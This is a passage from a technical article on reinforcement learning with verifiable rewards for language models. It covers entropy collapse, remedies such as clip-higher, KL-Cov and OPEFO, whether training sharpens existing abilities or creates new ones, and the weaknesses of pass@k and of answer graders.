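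The researchers' predictions are better evidence than the curve's fit, because two quantities that both change fast and then level off will often fit a curve with two constants, whether or not one causes the other. Using only the first 36 training steps, the researchers predicted the performance of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. They also found about the same curve with three different training algorithms. They caution that the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different entropy patterns.

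Later comparisons between methods fit the idea of a fixed ceiling less well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either eight updates per batch or one. In both runs, entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps. Yet average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 45.5% with eight updates and 50.1% with one. The runs also used different learning rates, but a ceiling that depended only on the model and data should not have moved by 4.6 points.

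Yu and colleagues likewise found no consistent link between entropy and accuracy across six training methods. With the GTPO method, entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the trained 7B model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model trained with GRPO solved 71.8%. These results come from single runs on one model family.

Petrenko and colleagues found that training runs scored better when their total entropy over the whole run was higher. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally. The link between total entropy and score was stronger on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by using software tools, than on competition mathematics. They suspect that their Qwen3 models had already been trained so much on competition mathematics that there was little left to discover.

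### Falling entropy, falling diversity and falling accuracy

Papers on self-training use "collapse" for a loss of entropy, for a loss of different correct solutions, and for a loss of accuracy. These can happen separately. In the worked case, suppose training removed C, the wrong answer, and left A five times as likely as B. Entropy would fall from 0.94 to 0.45, but the model would still produce both correct solutions and would no longer make mistakes.

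Yu and colleagues measure diversity with an effective number of solution strategies, which is $e$ raised to the entropy among valid correct solutions:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q(z) \log q(z)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the share of valid correct solutions that use strategy $z$. If A is five times as common as B among these solutions, $N$ is 1.57, whether or not the model also produces C. By the time the policy gradient has brought the model to 99% accuracy, $N$ has fallen to 1.14, and this drop represents lost exploration.

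In these experiments, every trained model with a reported figure lost some diversity. The 7B models kept between 86% and 96% of their original effective number of strategies, and those that kept more also had higher pass@64 on MATH500. GTPO kept the least and had the lowest pass@64, 89.6% compared with 94.8% for the untrained model. Its near-zero entropy hurt its performance little on a single attempt but more over many. The comparison covers only five trained 7B models, so the correlation needs further testing.

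Policy entropy also includes noise that isn't worth preserving. For example, a model that has lost track of a calculation may find many next tokens equally plausible. Yu and colleagues found higher average token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones for all 12 models they compared. Hard problems might cause both failure and uncertainty, so the researchers also compared successes and failures on the same questions. Failures still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten.

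This shows that an entropy figure mixes useful variety with confusion, but the entropy of failed attempts may still be useful, because a model trying an unfamiliar method is also uncertain and usually wrong. To find out whether extra entropy is noise, developers have to raise it and see whether the model then solves more problems when given many attempts at each.

### Rise and collapse in accuracy

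Accuracy on the training task itself can also fall. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed its tests and 0 otherwise. Lin used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which doesn't compare rollouts with each other as GRPO does. In a diagnostic run of 200 steps, the share of attempts that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end, though the training data and the reward stayed the same.

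That was one run with one random seed. Lin's main experiments repeat a shorter procedure with several seeds. Each chain consists of ten "campaigns" of up to 20 steps, and each campaign after the first starts from a model the previous one produced.

| Method (7B model) | Pass rate at the end of the chain | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
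| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

The early-stopping rule ends a campaign three steps after the previous campaign's peak, within limits, and passes on the best checkpoint instead of the last. GRPO without this rule did almost as well. Its accuracy still fell within a campaign, by an average of 16.5 percentage points from peak to end, compared with 17.6 for REINFORCE. GRPO did better over the chain because its models kept more of their progress from one campaign to the next. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped in two chains, but accuracy in the third fell to zero in the last campaign.

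The 17-point drop probably overstates how much the model got worse. Pass rates in these experiments swing widely from step to step. One 20-step run, for example, started at 63% and ended at 81%, but averaged only 27%. The peak of a campaign is the highest of about 20 readings, so it would normally exceed the last reading even if the model were not getting worse.

The absolute scores are also a reason for caution. Lin reports a pass rate of 25.0% on held-out problems for the untrained 7B model, which is higher than any average in the table. By those figures, early stopping and GRPO limited the harm of training but produced no net gain. The paper's evaluations are also inconsistent. Models trained for five campaigns with plain REINFORCE score 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% in another.

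Lin attributes the collapse to a policy that narrows around brittle patterns. That may be right, but the experiments measured accuracy and not entropy or diversity, so they can't show whether the policy narrowed or was damaged in some other way. Yu and colleagues saw a similar fall that clearly involved something else. In one of their 7B runs, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps as answers grew until they hit the length limit. The share of outputs with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

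### One comparison of several remedies

Xu and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same training problems for each. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, along with pass@32 on the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | – | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | – | 50.1% | 61.3% |
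| Entropy bonus | objective | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-higher | update | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | update | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | update | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO (entropy-flow control) | update | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Xu and colleagues, who developed OPEFO, picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, so all the accuracies are somewhat inflated. OPEFO is best compared with the second row because it uses one update per batch, while the other remedies use eight and are best compared with the first. Those other remedies all improved average accuracy over the first row, but only KL-Cov improved AIME pass@32, and by a trivial amount. These results are disappointing if the remedies are meant to keep the model exploring.

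### Changing the objective

An entropy bonus adds entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J_{\text{bonus}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \beta\, \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy began to rise uncontrollably and answers became much longer. Average accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with GRPO, but pass@32 fell by nearly ten points on AIME and was also lower on the three other benchmarks they tested. This is the best evidence for the objection that high entropy can be noise, because the model became more random and solved fewer problems in 32 attempts. The exact size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper reports 46.9% for this model with eight attempts and 43.9% with sixteen, and pass@k cannot fall as $k$ rises if both figures come from the same rollouts.

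A fixed bonus has no way to respond to what entropy is doing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that adjusts $\beta$ to keep entropy above a threshold, such as its level before training. Petrenko and colleagues' method, REPO, gets a similar effect by changing the advantage of each token:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(a) = A(a) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi]\big)$$

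REPO gives unlikely tokens a larger advantage than likely ones when they are correct, and a smaller penalty when they are wrong. A controller doubles the strength of this adjustment whenever entropy is below its starting level and halves it whenever entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, the adjustment changes sign. REPO needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, whereas an exact entropy bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory.

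REPO outperformed GRPO on both AppWorld and competition mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues also took models trained on one of these tasks and trained them on the other, with three seeds each. The GRPO models, which had lost entropy on the first task, learned the second poorly, while the REPO models kept improving. A developer who plans several stages of training therefore has a reason to preserve entropy even when doing so does not improve the current score.

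The initial entropy is a questionable target, though. In the worked case it is 0.94, while a model that always chose between A and B could have an entropy of at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. To stay at 0.94, the model would have to keep giving the wrong answer almost 10% of the time.

KL penalties, an older remedy, preserve variety but also limit learning. In Lin's chained experiments, each new campaign used the previous campaign's damaged model as its reference. Three successive campaigns ended at 7%, 10% and 8% with a KL penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. These are single runs with very noisy scores, but they show no benefit from the penalty.

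Developers can also reward success over several attempts. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train on pass@k directly, on the grounds, as Lin reports, that rewarding single attempts pushes a policy towards conservative, similar actions. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is larger for harder problems. With $k = 8$, it is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.013 for one it solves 60% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and almost stops on easy ones, where training reduces entropy the most.

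For any single problem, however, the gradient points in the same direction as before. In the worked case, A would still gain on B, but about 76 times more slowly. Pass@k training protects B mainly by barely updating the model on this problem, so the model keeps failing 40% of its single attempts at it.

A novelty bonus gives a larger reward to rarer solutions to the same problem. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck add a reward based on how a solution's probability ranks within its batch. In the worked case, if B receives an extra reward of $b$, the pushes on the logits become $0.20 - 0.05b$ for A and $0.04 + 0.09b$ for B. These are equal when $b$ is about 1.14, so B needs more than twice A's reward for its logit to rise as fast as A's.

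If wrong solutions can also earn a bonus of that size, a novel wrong answer would score higher than an ordinary correct one. Limiting the bonus to correct solutions avoids this, but the system still needs a way to identify novel solutions. A solution can be improbable because it takes a new approach or because it is oddly worded. Yu and colleagues' grouping by strategy would be a better basis for a bonus, but it needs a second model to judge each solution, which adds computation and another source of error.

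### Changing the update

GRPO normally limits increases and decreases in a token's probability equally, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in both directions. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses clip-higher, which raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 can normally rise only to 0.012 before the next batch, or to 0.0128 with clip-higher.

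Xu and colleagues confirmed that the upper limit tends to stop tokens that would increase entropy, while the lower limit tends to stop tokens that would reduce it. In the mathematics experiments of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit altogether raised entropy, and removing the lower limit reduced it.

Cui and colleagues compared clip-higher with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks and reported the results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a user guide for the verl training library. With clip-higher, Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.2%. Its 2024 AIME score rose from 21.8% to 35.6%, but its MATH-500 score fell from 84.2% to 77.2%. The 7B model's average barely changed, from 38.6% to 38.8%.

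Clip-higher does not adjust to the current level of entropy, and Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise uncontrollably in some of their runs. They built a version called ADAPO that moves the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.32, raising it by 5% when entropy is below its starting level and lowering it by 5% when entropy is above. Neither version has any effect with one update per batch, because the old and new probabilities are then identical and no token reaches a limit.

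Cui and colleagues base two remedies on the covariance rule. Both compute how much each token contributes to the covariance and weaken the updates for a few tokens with high values. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) summarises the two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Clip-Cov randomly selects a few of the tokens whose covariance lies in a chosen range and removes them from the update. KL-Cov penalises any change in the policy on the tokens with the highest covariance.

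| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These averages from verl are not simple means of the seven benchmark scores, but both covariance methods are also well ahead when the scores are weighted equally. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as with GRPO once the GRPO run had levelled off. The larger gain on the larger model is encouraging, since many training tricks help less as models grow.

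Clip-Cov seems harder to use reliably. Yu and colleagues were using it in the run where accuracy fell to 0.2%. Around the time it failed, most batches contained only wrong answers, so those batches had no differences in reward to learn from, and few tokens had high enough covariance to trigger the rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a model to act as an agent, reports better results. After several other methods had failed, Clip-Cov held entropy in a band that drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64, while removing only 0.02% of the tokens. *What Broke & Why* warns against confusing its settings with a later default that removes five times as many.

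OPEFO, Xu and colleagues' method, changes the weight of every token instead of singling out a few. It estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then adds up the increases $U$ and the decreases $D$ in the batch. It multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1 + \lambda$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1 - \lambda$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the expected net change is zero. Unlike clip-higher, OPEFO works with one update per batch, and it adds almost no computation. It scored 52.4%, against 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch, and its AIME pass@32 was 62.4%, against 61.3%.

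Balancing the updates may not have caused this improvement. Xu and colleagues report that $\lambda$ was positive throughout training but averaged only 0.001, which would change most updates by about a tenth of a percent. They also tried a constant $\lambda$ of 0.001, which scored 49.8%, no better than the correct baseline of 50.1%. Their table shows this as a gain because it uses a baseline of 45.5%, which is the score for GRPO with eight updates per batch. OPEFO's advantage could come from a few steps in which $\lambda$ was much larger, or from chance and the choice of checkpoints.

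### Changing the sampling

Changing the objective or the update can help only with solutions that appear in the rollouts. If B's probability has fallen to 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts includes it less than 2% of the time. Training can raise the temperature, as B-STaR does between rounds, or take some rollouts from a different model, such as a weaker model or an earlier checkpoint that still produces varied answers. If the other model gives B a probability of 10%, a group of 16 rollouts from that model includes B about 81% of the time.

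The standard update removes most of this benefit because it multiplies each rollout's advantage by the ratio $\rho$, which for B is 0.001/0.1, or 0.01. B appears 100 times as often, but each appearance has a hundredth of the weight, so the average update stays the same. To gain from the second model, a developer has to drop or limit this correction. The policy then learns partly by imitation, and it may pick up the weaker model's habits along with its variety.

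A system can also restart from its own earlier attempts. ExIt (Exploratory Iteration), which Minqi Jiang, Andrei Lupu and Yoram Bachrach introduced in 2025, turns attempts from training into new problems in which the model has to improve its earlier solution. It more often selects starting points where scores vary most within a GRPO group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model solves these about half the time, so ExIt avoids many of the groups that give GRPO nothing to learn from.

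Restarting helps most with problems that need several unlikely steps. Suppose a solution requires two ideas and the model has a 5% chance of finding each. A fresh attempt succeeds one time in 400, and a group of 16 contains a success about 4% of the time. If the model starts from an attempt that already has the first idea, a group of 16 contains a success 56% of the time. Such an attempt is hard to recognise as promising, because a verifier that checks only the final answer gives it the same zero as every other failure. Restarting therefore suits tasks that award partial scores, such as making a program faster, much better than mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

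## Does the loop find new abilities or make old ones more reliable?

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now usually solve problems it used to solve once in twenty attempts. Researchers call the second case sharpening, because training moves probability onto outputs the model could already produce. If the loop only sharpens, the model will stop improving once it reliably does whatever the base model could occasionally do. Further progress would then require a better base model or outside data.

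### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a runner-up for the best paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k than the base models when k was small, but lower pass@k when k was large.

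Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of such curves in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and sampled 512 answers per problem from each version of the model on 120 AIME problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

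The top of the table reflects reliability, and the bottom reflects how many problems a model can solve at all. A problem the base model solves once in 200 attempts adds almost nothing to its pass@1, but has a 72% chance of counting towards its pass@256. The base model has many such problems, so its score keeps climbing with more attempts. If training had added new problems to those the base model could already solve, the trained model should have stayed ahead.

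Two models can also reach the same pass@256 by solving different problems. Yue and colleagues therefore analysed coverage, meaning which problems each model solves, and perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that the trained models' abilities were "bounded by the base model". Their claim covers current RLVR methods, not reinforcement learning in general or distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions. According to a 2026 summary of the paper, a distilled model kept scoring well above its base model as k grew.

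### The arithmetic of rare successes

One reason to expect a limit is that the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. By the same formula as for pass@k, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. With $p = 0.001$ and $G = 16$, this is about 1.6%, so the model learns nothing from the other 98.4% of groups. If $p$ is one in a million, only about 16 groups in a million contain a success. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had about 333,000 groups. Even if every question had been that hard, DeepSeek could have expected only about five groups to contain a success.

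Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many such groups a model needs. They built a text game in which an agent has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. In most games, each try with the key has a four in five chance of opening the chest. In a few games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed try looks the same whether or not the lock has changed, so the agent has to decide when to stop using the key. If the lock has changed in 5% of games, the hammer becomes the better choice after two failures.

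The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million of these games, so they could control how often the models saw a player switch tools at the right moment. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for escaping the room in time. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned to make the switch when it had appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions in the games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it had appeared in at most one in 232. In those 90 runs, training reduced the small probability that the base model had given the switch by between a quarter and a half.

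Before each run, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. When that number was about 10, one run in ten learned the switch. Half the runs learned it at about 35, and nine in ten at about 80. A second success in the same group added little, so very large groups wasted attempts. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, one run in ten learned the switch with groups of 256, while nine in ten did with groups of 4 or 16.

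These results support the idea that training only strengthens behavior that already appears in the model's samples, but they count against a fixed limit on what the model can learn. When the researchers gave the one-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, almost exactly as their count predicted. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised successful runs from one in ten to all ten.

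The skill also transferred between obstacles. In 138 of 210 runs, the model didn't learn to switch tools on any of the nine obstacles tested, and in 53 it learned to switch on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. So a model can improve at a problem without succeeding on it, as long as it succeeds often enough on others that need the same skill. The calculation with $p$ for a single problem leaves out this effect, so it is too pessimistic wherever skills transfer.

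The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate required two to three times as many. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the game's language had 108 words. The experiment shows how rare an ability can be and still be learnable, but it doesn't show training creating one from nothing, because the base models could always produce the switch, however rarely.

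### Sharpening in pretrained models

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RLVR on 30 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma calls this decisive for that set-up and cancelled a longer run because of it. But the fall in pass@64 is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19, which could easily be chance. Better evidence is that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had never solved, though ten problems and 200 steps make a small test.

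Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, used a sparse autoencoder to study what changed inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during training. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can often interpret. The researchers applied one fixed set of features to every checkpoint to see which ones training strengthened. These mostly concerned layout, such as the breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer.

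The researchers then artificially strengthened those features in the base model. The share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning to put answers in the format the grader required, rather than from new or more reliable reasoning.

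To test directly for new ability, Du and colleagues collected 29 grade-school problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. Given 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. Reinforcement learning clearly sharpened an existing ability here, but the problems were not hard for the base model, which solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. We can infer little from this result about problems that a base model solves one time in ten thousand.

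When Du and colleagues continued a run of the first model for 2,000 steps, its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. That may be right, but sharpening would also raise single-attempt accuracy.

### Longer training, agents and curricula

The main evidence against a fixed boundary comes from training that runs longer, covers more varied tasks or helps the model with the hardest problems. In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Verma summarises their method as a combination of more training steps, a wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model used in the KL penalty.

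The puzzle experiments suggest why the ProRL recipe might work. More training steps and more varied tasks give the model more chances to use a rare skill successfully. A strong KL penalty increased the number of successful groups needed by about 50%, and resetting the reference model should weaken that effect. Verma did not test the ProRL recipe, so the 200-step result is weak evidence against it.

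*KARL* (2026), a paper from Databricks, reports gains beyond sharpening. Databricks trained agents that answer questions by repeatedly searching a document collection and reading the results. One agent, based on the open model GLM 4.5 Air, trained for three rounds on questions that require a report drawn from many biomedical abstracts. Its max@k, the best score among k attempts, rose after every round at every k measured, up to 16. After the third round, the trained agent's best of two reports scored higher than the base model's best of 16.

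The researchers trained another agent to identify a person or thing from several clues, and compared 16 attempts per question before and after training. Of the questions the base model failed all 16 times, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least once. They had removed these questions from the training set, so the agent can't have learned their answers.

That figure lacks a control, however. Some of the "unsolved" questions would have become solved if the researchers had run the base model again, and the comparison does not show how many. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question fails 16 times in a row about 19% of the time, and would then have an 81% chance of solving it at least once in another 16 attempts. At 95% confidence, 16 failures only rule out success rates above about 17%.

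Long tasks also blur the distinction between new ability and reliability. Suppose a search requires 20 good decisions in a row and the model gets each right 70% of the time. It completes the search about once in 1,250 attempts, and its pass@16 is 1.3%. If training raises each decision to 90%, pass@16 becomes 87%. The model hasn't learned a new kind of decision, but it can now usually complete, within 16 attempts, a task it almost never completed before. In KARL's training data for the clue questions, the base model's searches had a median of 50 steps, so small gains in reliability at each step could compound in this way.

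In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they sample the current model up to 256 times per training problem. They pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that are just too hard for it to solve in 256. A teacher model supplies worked solutions to these 20 problems, and the student trains on those solutions before GRPO begins.

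Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the number of test problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350 with the method. The models trained with it solved 226 problems that their base versions had not. Since the number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, they must also have failed to solve 38 that the base versions had solved.

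I would not treat these gains as proof that the loop can expand a model's abilities by itself. The teacher's solutions come from outside the loop, so the result fits the earlier finding that distillation adds abilities. The baselines also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 on a single attempt before their training, but Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, a less extensively trained version of the same model. A difference this large suggests that something in the evaluation, perhaps the prompt or a limit on answer length, lowered the model's score. Training that fixed such a problem would raise pass@256 without teaching the model any mathematics.

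### A few decisions that the base model would not make

To find where the trained model's advantage comes from, Zhang and colleagues also ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on the same text. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, a program used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from using the trained model alone (19.3%). Verma similarly found that half of the change in log-probability from RLVR fell on the 5% of tokens where it was largest, and that these were mostly tokens the base model had been uncertain about.

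Some of the gain was surprisingly superficial. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. But most of the gain came from choices later in the answer, and simple rules could not reproduce it. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model pauses to check its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

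These experiments are evidence against the most literal version of sharpening, in which training only makes the base model's likely outputs likelier. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, a method that approximates raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. It improved accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model had learned something about which unlikely tokens to choose.

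The hybrid of the two models also reached 67.5% on pass@256, 6.1 percentage points above the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). So the useful decisions do not have to come with the loss of variety, which is encouraging for methods that try to preserve diversity during training. The hybrid led the base model by 5.9 points, but the interval for that difference (−0.3 to 10.7) includes zero. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that this does not prove that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths the base model lacks.

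### How far can we trust pass@k?

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of finding it within 256 attempts. A model that can narrow the answer down to 50 equally likely candidates has a 99% chance, even if it can't solve the problem. Guessing particularly helps a model whose answers vary. Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 after training, so some of the base model's late rise may come from lucky guesses.

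Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) make the related argument that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses, so a trained model can score lower on pass@k while its reasoning improves. Evaluators can check this by grading the reasoning as well as the answer, and Cai and colleagues note that studies that do this have been more favourable to RLVR. However, the grader is often another model and can make mistakes. Guessing is also a weaker explanation for programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues included programming benchmarks in their comparison.

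The conclusion can depend on the choice of k. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions up to 16 attempts, and interprets this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But Zhang and colleagues' trained model was 8.4 points ahead at 16 attempts and had no lead at 256. Results at 16 attempts, including KARL's, therefore can't show whether a lead would last with more attempts.

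Easy benchmarks cause the opposite problem. Before Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it could already solve 95.4% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. That left 23 problems, so even a method that greatly expanded the model's abilities could have raised that score by at most 4.6 points.

A high pass@256 is also useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer among the 256 attempts. People without a verifier often take the most frequent answer instead. Zhang and colleagues did this with 16 attempts per problem, and the base model got 16.7% right on average across the four years of AIME, compared with 25.8% for the trained model. In the same experiment, pass@16 was 30.0% for the base model and 40.0% for the trained model, so the base model often found a correct answer that a user could not have picked out by voting.

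### Is a one-in-a-million success an ability?

A language model that samples from its full probability distribution gives every text some probability, so every solution is among its possible outputs even before training. If training adds an ability only when it makes an impossible output possible, then no training could ever add one. On this view, a model that went from solving a problem once in a million attempts to solving it half the time has learned nothing new.

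AlphaZero shows how odd this standard is. A chess player that picks at random from about 30 legal moves each turn has roughly a one in $10^{59}$ chance of choosing any particular sequence of 40 moves. It could in principle play a brilliant game, but nobody would say it already knew how to play chess and training only made it more reliable.

The sampling settings also limit which outputs a model can produce. Zhang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each position. A solution that contains a discarded token has zero probability, however many attempts the model gets.

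It makes more sense to define a model's abilities as the set of problems it can solve within a given budget, such as 1,000 attempts. The puzzle experiments show that reinforcement learning can expand this set in principle. It is still unclear how rare a skill can be in a large pretrained model before ordinary RLVR fails to learn it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* points out that many commercial "RL models" also train on written solutions, and suggests isolating the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero. Running both on difficult programming problems with thousands of attempts each would be a useful test of whether the crossing persists in a much larger model. The test would need no new training, but it would not show how rare the skills were to begin with.

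To measure that, researchers could create problems that combine two techniques the model already knows separately, since Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. They could check answers with a proof checker or a strict set of unit tests, which lucky guesses would be unlikely to pass. They would sample the base model about 300,000 times on each test problem, because ruling out a success rate above one in 100,000 takes roughly that many failures. They would then train the model, without a teacher, on other problems that need the same combination, using several seeds because runs near the threshold can succeed or fail by chance.

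If the trained model solved the test problems within a few dozen attempts, reinforcement learning would have produced an ability that nobody could have got from the base model in a reasonable number of attempts. If it learned only combinations that the base model already found once in a few hundred attempts, "sharpening" would fairly describe what RLVR does. As a first step, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried their puzzles on the pretrained model OLMo-3-7B, but the model could not yet play whole games reliably enough for them to train it.

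## What does the reward model do, and what happens when it is wrong?

A model can find a rare solution and still fail to learn it, because training reinforces only what the scorer accepts. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four correct answers in the usual form, three wrong answers, and one correct answer reached by a new method and written in an unusual form. If the scorer rejects that last answer, half the group passes. GRPO then gives the four accepted answers an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, so training discourages the new method as strongly as the mistakes.

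Accepting a wrong answer can do even more damage. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone correct answer, although the group should have provided no training signal. Each scoring error also affects what the model tries next.

### Six kinds of outside grader

| Grader | What people supply | What it tends to miss | Where it works |
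|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A correct answer to each problem | Correct answers in an unexpected form, and faulty reasoning behind correct ones | Problems with one short answer |
| Unit tests | Tests for each task | Bugs that no test covers | Programming |
| Proof checker | A formal statement of each problem | Formal statements that don't match the intended problem | Formal mathematics |
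| Outcome reward model | Comparisons or ratings of whole answers | Flaws in answers unlike its training data | Open-ended writing and general assistance |
| Process reward model | Ratings of individual steps | Bad logic in familiar wording | Reasoning in several steps |
| Language model as judge | A list of criteria (a rubric) or a reference answer | Wrong answers that look right, and qualities the rubric leaves out | Medical advice, research summaries |

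Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three common rule-based checkers on mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones. For example, a checker may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A checker that works well early in the loop may therefore limit the model's improvement later.

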